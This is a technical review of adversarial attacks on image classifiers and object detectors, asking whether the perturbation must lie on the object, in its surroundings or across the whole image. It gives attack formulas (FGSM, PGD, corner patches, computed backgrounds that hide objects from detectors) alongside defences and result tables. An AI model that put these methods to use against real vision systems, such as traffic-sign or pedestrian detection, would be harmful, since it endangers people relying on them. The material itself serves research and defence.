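# Where an adversarial perturbation must lie: on the object, around it, or across the whole image

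## What is a local perturbation, and what counts as context?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a vision model give a wrong output. It can be noise too faint for a person to notice, or a printed sticker that anyone can see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts the discovery behind this field. Szegedy and others had found that several kinds of machine learning model, including the best neural networks of the time, mislabel images that differ only slightly from images they label correctly. One can ask how large such a change has to be and where in the image it has to lie.

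Suppose an attacker wants a model to misread the stop sign in a photograph of a street. The attacker could alter pixels on the sign, on the road and parked cars around it, or across the whole photograph. The sign is the target object, which is the object whose label or detection the attacker wants to change. Its context is everything else in the image, including other objects, the background and the scene as a whole. A local perturbation stays within one region, on or off the target object. A whole-image perturbation may change every pixel, usually by a small amount.

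### Classifiers, detectors and three ways to fool a detector

The image classifiers that most attacks assume return one label for a whole image. An object detector returns a category, a box and a confidence score for each object it finds. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) defines detection as both stating that an object of some class is present and locating it. Because a classifier's single label covers both the sign and the road, it is not very surprising if pixels on the road affect that label. It is much less obvious whether changes to the road can alter a detector's output for the sign, which is separate from its outputs for other objects.

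Many experiments on context use Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a detector built from two networks that share most of their layers. The shared layers turn the full image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each position holds a list of numbers describing the part of the image around it. At each position, the first network, called the region proposal network, scores nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, for "objectness", the likelihood that the box holds an object of any category. A typical grid has about 2,400 positions, and therefore about 21,600 boxes, and about 300 proposals go on to the second network. That network gives each proposal a category, or marks it as background, and corrects the edges of its box.

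The second stage crops the proposal's features from the shared feature map, not from the photograph. *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016) explains that running every crop through the network again would duplicate computation. Because the features are cropped after they are computed, those inside the sign's box already depend on pixels outside it that fall within their receptive field (the part of the image that can influence a given unit of a network).

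*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals an attacker may have. A miscategorization attack makes the detector assign the object to a wrong category. A hiding attack makes it miss the object, either because the confidence score drops too low or because the object passes for background. An appearing attack makes it report an object where there is only background. Papers differ in what they count as success. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) studies miscategorization and counts an attack as successful when the detector reports the label the attacker wanted with an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) above 0.3, regardless of what happens to the other objects.

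The test images for detectors come mostly from two photo datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. PASCAL VOC has 20 categories and an average of 2.3 objects per image. MS COCO averages 7.7 objects per image. Lin and colleagues planned 91 categories for it, but the 2014 release, which most experiments use, has 80. They report that over 60% of PASCAL VOC images contain a single object category, compared with 10% of MS COCO images. This difference matters for studies of context because a VOC image may have no second category that is inconsistent with a false label.

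### Context as pixels and context as labels

If context is everything other than the target object, it is a set of pixels. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) defines context through co-occurrence, meaning which categories appear together in photographs. If an attacker relabels a crosswalk as a boat and leaves the rest of the street alone, the labels no longer fit together. Cai and colleagues estimate co-occurrence as p(c′|c), the relative frequency with which category c′ appears given that category c does. In their example, it is 0.46 for a chair given a table. They also include the usual distance between two objects and their usual sizes, both scaled by the image diagonal.

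Li and colleagues count four kinds of relation as context: between regions of the same object, between different objects, between an object and the background, and between an object and the whole scene. This is broader than co-occurrence, which leaves out the background and so cannot help against hiding or appearing attacks. It is also broader than the definition used above in one respect, because it includes relations within the target object. For example, two proposals that both cover the stop sign should agree, and Li and colleagues count that agreement as context.

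### How an attacker computes a perturbation

A mask records where the change may lie. Let x be the original image and δ an array of changes, one for each pixel value. Let M be an array of the same shape that holds 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere. The attacked image is

x′ = x + M⊙δ,

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, use this formula with masks of different sizes. With M equal to 1 on the sign alone, the perturbation is local and on the target; with M equal to 1 everywhere except on the sign, it lies wholly in the context; with M equal to 1 everywhere, it covers the whole image. An adversarial patch fits the same formula. It is a visible local perturbation whose pixels may take any value, so the only limit on δ is that the result must still be a legal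 image.

The standard ways to find δ all use the gradient of the loss. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on image x when the right answer is y. Its gradient with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel value in that direction by the full permitted amount ε, in one step:

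δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) repeat the step many times at a smaller size, a method called I-FGSM. After each step they recompute the gradient and clip every pixel value to within ε of the original. Each step changes a value by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, and they use 20 steps for ε = 16. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that is essentially the same procedure. They restart it from many random points within the permitted range.

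An attacker who wants one particular wrong label reverses the sign and lowers the loss for that label. Cai and colleagues attack a detector using its training loss, computed with the attacker's list of labels, boxes and scores as the ground truth. To keep the noise local, the attacker applies only the part of each step that falls inside the mask.

"On the object" usually means inside the object's bounding box, which can also include pixels outside the object, such as those in the corners. Li and colleagues confine their digital noise to the box that human annotators drew around the object. Lin and colleagues show an example in which most of the pixels in a tight box around a person are not on the body.

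### Which pixels change, and which labels

The pixel extent of an attack is the set of pixels the attacker may change. The label extent is the set of objects whose labels the attacker tries to change. The two are easy to confuse because writers use "perturb an object" for both.

In Li and colleagues' version of the stop sign example, the sign stands at a road crossing with zebra stripes, and the attacker wants the detector to report a speed limit sign. The attacker can put noise on the sign alone and target only its label, so that pixel extent and label extent coincide. The attacker can also spread faint noise over the entire photograph and still target only the sign's label. The attack plan, which lists the labels wanted for the whole scene, then contains "speed limit" for the sign and the true label for everything else. A third option is to spread the same faint noise and relabel other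 objects as well. In the example given in *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), a speed limit sign does not belong at an intersection, so the attacker also tries to turn the intersection into things that usually accompany such a sign, such as other cars. Objects relabelled or inserted for this purpose are called helper objects.

Cai and colleagues compare attacks with and without helper objects. According to their method section, the noise covers the whole image in both cases, although they describe the version without helpers as one that "only perturbs the victim object". This baseline therefore differs from their own attack in label extent but not in pixel extent. A reader who took the phrase to be about pixels would conclude that altering the surroundings worked better than altering the object, which the experiment did not test.

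### What it means to need a region

Asking which regions an attacker needs is only meaningful if the size of the change is limited, since otherwise the attacker could paint a speed limit sign over the stop sign. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and it is usually a maximum change ε per pixel value. At a given budget, the attacker needs a region more if attacks succeed less often when the mask prevents changes to it.

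Part of the answer follows from logic alone. Mądry and colleagues treat an attack as a maximization: from a set of allowed perturbations, the attacker picks the one with the highest loss. With a mask, the best result is

V(M) = max J(θ, x + M⊙δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Let mask A cover the sign and mask B the whole image. B permits every perturbation that A permits, since the attacker can make the same change to the sign and leave every other pixel as it was. Hence V(A) ≤ V(B). The same holds whenever one mask contains the other, for any measure of success applied to both. So when a whole-image attack beats an attack on the sign at an equal per-pixel limit, only the size of the gap is informative.

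The argument assumes a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, with a single goal. It cannot rank the sign against the road, because neither mask contains the other, so that comparison requires an experiment. It also does not cover an attack that enlarges the label extent along with the pixel extent, since that attacker is maximizing a different objective. Cai and colleagues caution that, at a fixed budget, too many helper objects may weaken the effect on the target.

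V(M) is also the best possible result, and actual attacks may not find it. The loss that a gradient search tries to increase has many local maxima, and Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure a given attack has found the worst case. Their own evidence is fairly reassuring, since PGD ended at very similar losses, with no outliers, from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. But these were small images from MNIST and CIFAR10, and the researchers do not rule out isolated higher maxima. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) points to another problem, saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the loss could still rise in some direction.

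A one-step attack can fall far short of the best perturbation available. A larger ε permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best attack cannot get weaker as ε grows. Yet when Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier's accuracy stayed roughly flat until ε reached 32. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), puts the error rate on ImageNet at about 63–69% for ε from 2 to 32. FGSM gained little from the larger ε, and there is no reason to expect it to make better use of extra pixels.

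Transfer weakens the argument further. A black-box attacker, who cannot see inside the target model, often computes the perturbation on other models and relies on it to work on the target too. The maximum is then the maximum for those other models, and a larger mask may only help the attacker fit the noise to peculiarities that the target lacks. The drop in success can be large. When Cai and colleagues tested on PASCAL VOC with a per-pixel limit of 10, the baseline attack succeeded in 40.0% and 53.8% of cases on the two detectors used to compute the perturbation, but in only 9.2–27.4% on six other detectors, all published by 2021.

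### When regions compete for the budget

When the limit applies to each pixel separately, an attacker can change the road as well as the sign without having to change the sign any less. Goodfellow and colleagues show why the extra pixels help with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, changing every value by ε in the right direction shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with n, while the largest single change stays at ε.

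Other budgets limit the total. A limit on the L2 norm caps the square root of the sum of squared changes, and a limit on pixel count caps how many pixels may change at all. A larger mask still cannot hurt the best attack, because the attacker may ignore the added pixels. Using them, however, now draws on what is available for the rest. An invented linear model makes the difference plain. Let the object occupy 10,000 values with weights of size 3, and the context 90,000 values with weights of size 1. The largest possible shifts in the output are then:

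| Limit on the change | Object only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ε per value | 30,000ε | 90,000ε | 120,000ε |
| L2 norm at most ρ | 300ρ | 300ρ | 424ρ |
| At most 10,000 values, each by at most ε | 30,000ε | 10,000ε | 30,000ε |

Changing the context has three times the effect of changing the object under the per-pixel limit, the same effect under the L2 limit, and a third of the effect under the limit on count, where letting the attack change the context as well as the object adds nothing. The model is the same in all three rows, so two papers could disagree about whether the object or its surroundings matter more simply because they measured the change differently. The arithmetic illustrates the effect of each limit but does not predict what a real network will do, because real networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found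 them unusually non-linear in exactly the directions that FGSM picks.

Reddy and Gujral tested masks under both kinds of limit, on 50 ImageNet images and one classifier, Inception v3. They let the attacks change the whole image, then only a central region with 75%, 50% or 25% of the pixels. PGD, which has a per-pixel limit, caused a misclassification in 100%, 100%, 84% and 36% of cases. It also took about 23 times as many steps with the smallest mask as with the largest. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which penalizes the sum of squared changes and has no per-pixel limit, succeeded in 82%, 88%, 82% and 72% of cases. Its success rate fell more slowly, as one would expect of an attack that can change the remaining pixels more strongly. The rise from 82% to 88% amounts to three images and reflects an imperfect search, since a perfect one could not do better with fewer pixels. Because every mask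 was centred on the picture, the test measures the effect of shrinking the area but cannot show whether it matters if the changed pixels are on the object or beside it.

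## Can an image classifier be fooled without touching the object?

Several attacks published since 2017 change the label a classifier gives a photograph without altering the main object. It is less clear how much this restriction weakens an attack, because few experiments compare attacks on the object with attacks off it, and most of those used networks that are now old.

### Stickers and corner patches

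In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. The classifier VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence. They then laid a printed sticker on the table, and VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The sticker works on scenes its makers never saw, because they computed it over many images at once:

p̂ = arg max E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))].

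The function A rotates and rescales the patch p according to t, then pastes it into image x at place l. ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and the expectation E averages over training images, places and transformations. Brown and colleagues trained one such patch on five ImageNet classifiers together. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective at fooling them than the computed patch.

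The banana photograph shows a classifier failing although nothing has touched the object. The published success rates do not show this, because Brown and colleagues pasted the patch at random places in their test images, where it must sometimes have covered the object. The patch was also large. According to Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, it had to fill about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of cases, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the models. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report the sticker as a toaster and still recognize everything else. Later work gives reason to doubt that it would still recognize everything else. For example, *Attack Anything* (2024) tries to hide objects from detectors by altering only their background.

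Karmon and colleagues wanted noise that was smaller and never covered the object. They attacked Inception v3, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time, with a square of 42 × 42 pixels in an image of 299 × 299, just under 2% of the area. They put the square near a corner, where it was least likely to overlap the main object. The attack looks for the noise δ that maximizes

M(target | x′) − M(source | x′), with x′ = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙δ.

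The mask m marks the square, and the noise replaces the pixels there instead of adding to them. M is the score the network gives a label before converting the scores into probabilities. Each gradient step raises the score of the label the attacker wants and lowers the score of the original label.

Karmon and colleagues made two kinds of noise this way. They clip "image-domain" noise to the legal range of pixel values after every step, while "network-domain" noise may take any value. They compare network-domain noise to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. It is useful for probing the network, but no camera or printer could produce it, and it falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial patch.

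They also varied how general the noise had to be. They computed some of it for one image and one position, in up to 10,000 steps. To make the rest "universal", they drew a random image from a set of 100 and a random position at every step. They made universal patches for 14 target labels and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

| Noise | Wanted label with at least 90% confidence | Wanted label ranked first | Original label lost |
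|---|---|---|---|
| Network-domain, one image and position | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Network-domain, universal | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Image-domain, universal | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Only the bottom row concerns legal images. Even there, a small patch in the corner, computed without using the photograph, made the network output the attacker's chosen label in about three out of four cases. The noise computed for a single image was far more fragile. When Karmon and colleagues shifted it by one pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence.

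Success depended heavily on the target label. With image-domain noise, the baseball patch had an average target score of at least 0.80 on 38 of 40 source classes, while the volcano patch never exceeded 0.49. Karmon and colleagues suspect that a small square can imitate local texture more easily than the overall shape of a mountain.

Position also seems to have mattered, although the attack often worked even in the corner. When the universal network-domain patches were slid across whole images, the wanted label reached 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average, compared with 43% of attempts in the corner. These results don't separate positions on the object from positions beside it, so the gap could come from the object or from some weakness of corners.

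Brown and colleagues proposed that their patch fools the network because it is much more salient to the network than real objects. Karmon and colleagues tested this by repairing attacked images. They took gradient steps over the whole image until the network's classification changed, then found the 42 × 42 window that the repair had altered most. On six of eight measures, that window overlapped the patch in less than 1% of cases, and on the other two in a little over 5%. A window chosen at random would overlap a corner patch in 2–3% of cases. The repairs therefore concentrated elsewhere, often on features of the original object. This suggests where the label is easiest to restore, which may not be where the error came from.

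### Faint noise outside the object

A patch attack may change the patch's pixels by any amount, so its success does not show whether noise too faint to notice can also work from outside the object. Rothberg, Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to require that the noise be both faint and outside the object. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019), they used a second network to draw a box around the object, allowed no change inside the box, and ran PGD on the remaining pixels.

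Rothberg and colleagues tested an attack that leaves the object untouched on nine photographs, using Inception v3. Afterwards, the correct label was not among the network's top ten guesses for any of the nine, and its average confidence in that label had fallen from 0.71 to 0.0002. The network had already mistaken one of the nine, a kite, for an umbrella, so the attack overturned eight correct labels. In the photograph of a hammer, it changed only 15.5% of the pixels. Rothberg and colleagues describe the altered photographs as almost identical to the originals, although they don't give the limit they set on the noise for those nine. The sample is very small, but a few clear cases are enough to show that faint-looking noise can fool a classifier without touching the object.

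They also compared whole-image noise with background noise, which covered everything except the middle of the picture, on two sets of small images. Both kinds of noise had the same per-pixel limit of 0.3. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the classifier's loss was 61.80 under background noise and 68.19 under whole-image noise. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 2.96 and 54.00. Background noise still lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 95.17% to 59.26%. One plausible reason the gap in loss was so much smaller for MNIST is that the area around a digit is blank, so noise can add strokes there without competing with other detail.

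### What it costs to stay off the object

None of these experiments compares perturbing only the object with perturbing only the background under the same limit. Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) came closest with ordinary gradient noise in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lₚ Norms of Adversarial Examples*. They attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, convolutional networks published between 2012 and 2016, using 250 gradient-sign steps of about 1/255 each. A mask restricted every step to a central square, a frame along the edges or scattered pixels, and each of these was tested at about 17%, 28% and 45% of the image.

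Ozbulak and colleagues limited the total change to an image only by the range of legal pixel values. They then measured the size of the change in the examples that transferred, meaning that noise computed on one network fooled another. For each pair of networks, they started from 2,000 examples in which whole-image noise had transferred. On average, 76% still transferred when the noise had to stay in one region. That figure pools all three kinds of mask, so it is not the success rate for background noise alone.

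Their main finding is that regional noise often needs less distortion than whole-image noise. A perfect search would do at least as well with a larger mask, so the likely explanation is the sign step. It moves every permitted value by the same amount, whether or not that value matters to the classifier, so a larger mask can waste more distortion. On a 224 × 224 colour image, one step over all the pixels has an L2 norm of about 1.55, compared with about 0.64 for one step over 17% of them.

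Masks of equal size avoid this problem. With these, noise in the frame had a larger mean L2 norm than noise in the central square for all six pairs of networks and all three sizes, by between 6% and 89%. At the smallest size, the mean norm for scattered pixels, some of which must land on the object, was always between those two. The noise in the narrowest frame was also no longer faint. Its largest change to any value averaged 0.11–0.20 of the full range, compared with 0.02–0.07 for whole-image noise. However, the averages cover only the examples that transferred, which differ from mask to mask, and a frame is a rough stand-in for the background, since some objects reach the edge of the picture.

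Part of the difficulty comes from having fewer pixels to change, wherever they lie. Reddy and Gujral, who placed all their masks in the centre of the image, found that Carlini and Wagner's attack took about seven times as many steps with a quarter of the pixels as with all of them. The spread between its largest and smallest change roughly doubled. FGSM, which takes only one step, fared worst. Its success rate fell from 76% to 22%, with success defined as halving the network's confidence.

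The reported 289% increase in the spread of PGD's noise is inconsistent with the stated step size and limit, under which the spread could at most have doubled. The limit used in the experiments may have been looser than the stated one, so the PGD results are weak evidence about noise under a fixed limit.

A direct three-way comparison does exist for attacks that change only a handful of pixels. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, separated each image into foreground and background and let the attacker recolour a single pixel. The search needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate pixels and colours, mixes them, and retains whichever candidates most reduce the network's confidence in the true label. The attack succeeded in the following shares of 500 CIFAR-10 images and 420 ImageNet images:

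| Classifier | Any pixel | Foreground pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv (CIFAR-10) | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN (CIFAR-10) | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Changing a single background pixel can fool an image classifier, but confining the attack to the background eliminates more than half of its successes on average. Confining it to the foreground eliminates almost none. The ImageNet rates are based on few cases, since 1.0% for ResNet-50 is four images.

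Some of this gap reflects the difficulty of the search. When the attack changed five pixels, it fooled the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 on 79.0% of images from the foreground and 48.2% from the background. Wang and colleagues then ran nine separate searches per image, one for each wrong label, and counted an image if any of them succeeded. The rates rose to 90.6% and 66.8%, so background weaknesses were more common than a single search had found. These attacks limited the number of pixels changed. Limiting the change per pixel instead would probably favour the background more, because the background usually covers more of the image. In a set of 1,000 segmented images in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), the object filled about a fifth of the picture.

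The same work tested FGSM, an attack that limits the change to each pixel. Removing the noise that fell on the background made the classifiers substantially more robust. With most attacks, erasing noise afterwards would understate what an object-only attacker could do, because that attacker would have optimized the noise for the object alone. FGSM computes its gradient only once, on the clean image, so its noise on the object is the same whether or not it also changes the background. The test is therefore a fair comparison between object-only and whole-image FGSM, and it shows that the background noise contributed a good deal to the whole-image attack. It does not show how effective the background noise would have been alone.

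Norms may also be the wrong measure for an attacker who mainly wants to avoid a human observer's notice. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that people attend to the foreground, so corruption that would ruin the object leaves the meaning of the scene intact when it is in the background. On that view, an attacker can use stronger noise in the background, and a higher L2 norm there does not necessarily make the attack more noticeable.

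### Vision transformers

The networks in all these comparisons are convolutional. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and use a mechanism called attention to combine information across all of them. This might help an attacker who changes only pixels far from the object.

The evidence for patches is partly consistent with that. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) designed a patch that draws the attention of all tiles to itself. It covered 0.5% of the input, about one standard tile, and reduced some vision transformers' accuracy on ImageNet to as low as 0%. Ordinary gradient attacks tend to miss this weakness because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the tiles' content. But Lovisotto and colleagues fixed the patch's position in advance and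 optimized only its content, so they did not compare patches on the object with patches beside it.

Larger changes to the background also work. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) kept the object and used an image generator to paint a new background, which they optimized to mislead a classifier. They report an average drop of 68.71% in classifier performance on photographs selected because an ensemble including vision transformers had classified them well. *Noise or Signal* (2020) had reported that adversarially chosen backgrounds could fool models on 87.5% of images. Both papers confirm that the surroundings can decide the label. But replacing the background changes the scene, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of adding faint noise to the original background.

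Work from the last year still treats the old patches as threats. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a defence for vision transformers, singles out LaVAN because its noise need not overlap the object. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) tests another defence against both LaVAN and Brown and colleagues' patch on two transformer models, and reports accuracy within 2–3% of accuracy without an attack. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches made for convolutional networks caused transformers to miss people in 40.04% to over 99% of cases, depending on the model. None of these results isolates the effect of patch position.

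No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared object-only, background-only and whole-image noise on a current vision transformer under equal limits. Reddy and Gujral name transformers among the architectures that still need testing. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), where noise computed on a vision transformer gathered on the main object. This suggests that noise was more effective there, but the attack is a modified form of PGD, and the modification may have caused the concentration. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) offers a way to check, by reading off a classifier's prediction at each location while PGD runs. In its example, the attack flipped the predictions at particular locations one after another instead of shifting the whole image evenly towards the false label.

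## Can a detector be fooled by changes outside the object?

A detector gives a stop sign its own category, box and score, so an attacker has to change that output without altering the sign itself. Experiments published between 2019 and 2026 show that attackers can do this with a patch in the corner of the image, a new background, a few altered pixels near the object or printed strips on the ground. The experiments are weaker evidence that such attacks work as often as attacks on the object, because some did not include attacks on the object and the others changed a different amount of the image in those attacks. None of the outside attacks relabels other objects to make a false label fit the scene.

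### A patch in the corner of the image

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, attacked YOLOv2, a detector from 2016. YOLO detectors process the whole image in one pass. They divide it into a grid and, for each candidate box in each grid cell, output an objectness score and a score for every category, assuming the box holds an object. The detector's confidence in a category is the product of the objectness score and that category's score.

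Saha and colleagues tried to stop a detector from finding any object of one chosen category, such as people, by pasting a 100 × 100 pixel square near the top left corner of a 416 × 416 image. The square filled just under 6% of the image, about three times the share that Karmon and colleagues needed for a corner patch against a classifier. For each of the 20 PASCAL VOC categories, Saha and colleagues used only photographs in which the square touched no object of that category, although it could cover something else.

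The patch starts out black. At each of up to 250 steps, the attack adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the detector's loss on the true category in the grid cells where those objects are, then clips the pixels to legal values. It does not target objectness. When an object's category score falls, the detector may miss the object (hiding) or assign it the wrong category (miscategorization).

Saha and colleagues measured the damage by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects in a category and reports fewer false ones. Before computing it, they deleted any false detections on the patch. Otherwise, an attacker could lower the score by making the detector report imaginary objects there, without affecting its detection of real ones.

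A computed pattern covering a corner of the image lowered the score, averaged over the 20 categories, from 76.04 to 55.42. Covering the corner with a plain white square left the score at 76.33, and a square of random noise left it at 76.20, so the drop came from the pattern itself.

A single universal patch for each category, computed on half of the photographs and tested on the other half, did as much damage as patches made for single images, lowering the average from 76.85 to 56.24. The effect varied by category, with average precision falling from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes but only from 77.39 to 77.12 for dining tables. On KITTI, a set of street photographs in which the corner patch almost never touches a car or a pedestrian, universal patches lowered the score from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for pedestrians.

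Saha and colleagues also trained a corner patch to lower the detector's objectness scores, which reduced the average from 76.04 to 58.49 with up to 2,000 steps. To test whether the patch could impose a label of the attacker's choice, they took 500 photographs for each target category that did not contain it, and scored the detector as if every object in them belonged to that category. This score rose from 0 to 18.61 after 2,000 steps. A corner patch can therefore make some objects take a chosen label, but the score stayed far below what the detector achieves with the true labels.

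Saha and colleagues never put the patch on the object, so the experiment does not measure how much effectiveness the attack loses when the patch is in the corner. Their main results cover only the category under attack. They claim that the patch does not affect the detection of other categories, but they support this mostly with example images.

### Training a detector to use less context

If a detector errs because it uses distant pixels, training it to use fewer of them should help. Saha and colleagues built a defence on this idea and called it Grad-defense. During training, it measures how strongly each position in one of the network's later feature maps influences a detection. Let y be the detector's confidence in a detection with box B, and let A be the feature map, with channels k and positions (i, j). The influence of a position is

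β(i, j) = Σₖ |∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)|.

Grad-defense divides these values by their total so that they add up to 1. It then adds a term to the training loss, the negative of the share of influence that falls inside the box B. This term is lowest when all of the influence comes from inside B, so training discourages the use of context without forbidding it. The permitted region adapts to the size of each object.

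Saha and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. One was to train on photographs with an object from another photograph pasted in, so that context became a poor guide. Another was to shrink the filters in the later layers to 1 × 1, which stops those layers from combining neighbouring positions. The third was adversarial training, in which the detector learns from images that already carry patches. They computed new universal patches against each model, so the attacker knew each defence. The average scores were:

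| Model | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv2 | 76.85 | 56.24 |
| Grad-defense | 76.09 | 64.84 |
| Objects pasted out of context | 65.67 | 60.35 |
| 1 × 1 filters in later layers | 59.55 | 59.57 |
| Adversarial training, 30-step patches | 70.47 | 50.47 |
| Adversarial training, 2,000-step patches | 64.01 | 41.55 |

Grad-defense gained 8.6 points under attack and lost less than one point on clean images. Sheep and potted plants each fell by about five points, although the sheep score is based on only 36 test photographs. Against patches made for single images, the score rose less, from 55.42 to 61.31.

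The clearest evidence that the attack works through context is that the patch had no measurable effect on the model with 1 × 1 filters. However, that model had already lost 17 points of accuracy without an attack. Grad-defense scored higher under attack than the 1 × 1 model did without one, but the patch still lowered Grad-defense's score by 11 points. This may be because the penalty limits the influence of context on ordinary training images, while a patch with unrestricted pixel values can push the network into states that training never covered.

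Saha and colleagues also tried to recognize or weaken the patch directly. They trained a second network to spot attacked images, and it was right 98.27% of the time. When they included that network in the attack's loss, its accuracy on the attacked images fell to 5.54%, while the detector's score stayed low at 57.66. Blurring the image raised the score under attack to 71.53, but it fell to 53.25 when they computed new patches that accounted for the blur. A defence therefore needs testing against an adaptive attack.

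### Replacing everything around the objects

A corner patch leaves most of the background unchanged, whereas *Attack Anything* replaces all of it to try to hide every object at once. The attack cuts out every labelled object along its outline and replaces the rest of the photograph with a computed pattern, which may take any legal pixel values. The same pattern has to work for all images, so the researchers optimized it on the MS COCO training photographs and tested it on the validation set. Their loss rewards low objectness scores, small boxes and smooth colours.

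The share of the image that changes depends on how much of it the objects fill. If they fill a fifth of a photograph, the attack replaces the other four fifths. This is a larger intervention than faint noise or a patch, because it removes the real surroundings as well as adding a hostile pattern. A background of random noise is therefore an essential baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean average precision of three of the 19 detectors was:

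| Detector | Original background | Random noise | Pattern computed for this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.261 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.594 | 0.480 | 0.385 |
| TOOD | 0.619 | 0.530 | 0.463 |

*Attack Anything* highlights the 62.1% fall for YOLOv5x, the largest. Random noise caused less than a third of the total fall on the six YOLO models, but about half on ten other detectors, including Cascade R-CNN and TOOD. For those ten, losing the real background did roughly as much harm as the optimization added.

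The same random-noise baseline weakens the claim that the patterns transfer well between detectors. The pattern computed for YOLOv5x lowered TOOD's score to 0.502, only slightly below the 0.530 measured with random noise.

The attack failed most often on objects surrounded by other objects, such as people in a bus or a phone held in front of someone. This is consistent with detectors using nearby objects as evidence, because the attack leaves all of the objects intact and so preserves part of the context around each of these.

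In the physical test, the researchers displayed the pattern on an LED screen, filmed a bottle of cola in front of it and counted the share of frames in which a detector found the bottle. YOLOv5x found it in every frame with an ordinary background, in 85.3% with random noise on the screen, and in none with the pattern computed for that model. The corresponding shares for Faster R-CNN were 100%, 43.3% and 13.8%. Patterns again transferred inconsistently between models. With a pattern computed for the smallest YOLOv5 model, Faster R-CNN found the bottle in 91.4% of frames, more than twice as often as with random noise. The test shows that a pattern can hide a real object without touching it, but an attacker would rarely control the whole backdrop.

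*Attack Anything* also compares positions for the adversarial pattern in a simulation. The researchers rotated a 3D model of a car through 360 degrees on a plain grey background, with the pattern on the car, on the background or on both. YOLOv3 found the car in every frame when the pattern was on the car and in none when it was on the background. However, the comparison favors the background because the researchers had optimized the pattern to serve as one.

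The ACTIVE attack, whose pattern covers the object, is a fairer comparison. At the usual confidence threshold of 0.25, it hid the car in more frames than the background pattern on seven of ten detectors, and in fewer frames on two. SSD, for instance, found the car in 18.1% of frames with ACTIVE and in 93.3% with the background pattern. With a 3D model of a person, the background pattern did at least as well as ACTIVE on every detector at that threshold, though on six of the ten neither attack hid the person in any frame. The better place for a pattern therefore varied with the detector and the object, though the two patterns were also computed differently.

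### Changing the pixels that cause a detection

Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) compare positions more directly in *Out-of-the-box*. They first find a small set of pixels, which they call a minimal sufficient pixel set. The detector still detects the object when the rest of the image is masked, so they treat this set as a cause of the detection.

These sets often extend beyond the object's bounding box. For the smallest version of YOLOv11, tested on MS COCO photographs with a single detection, about 62% of the sets lay at least partly outside the box, but fewer than 1% lay wholly outside it. The share of the set inside the box rose with the detector's confidence, averaging 94% for detections with a confidence above 0.91.

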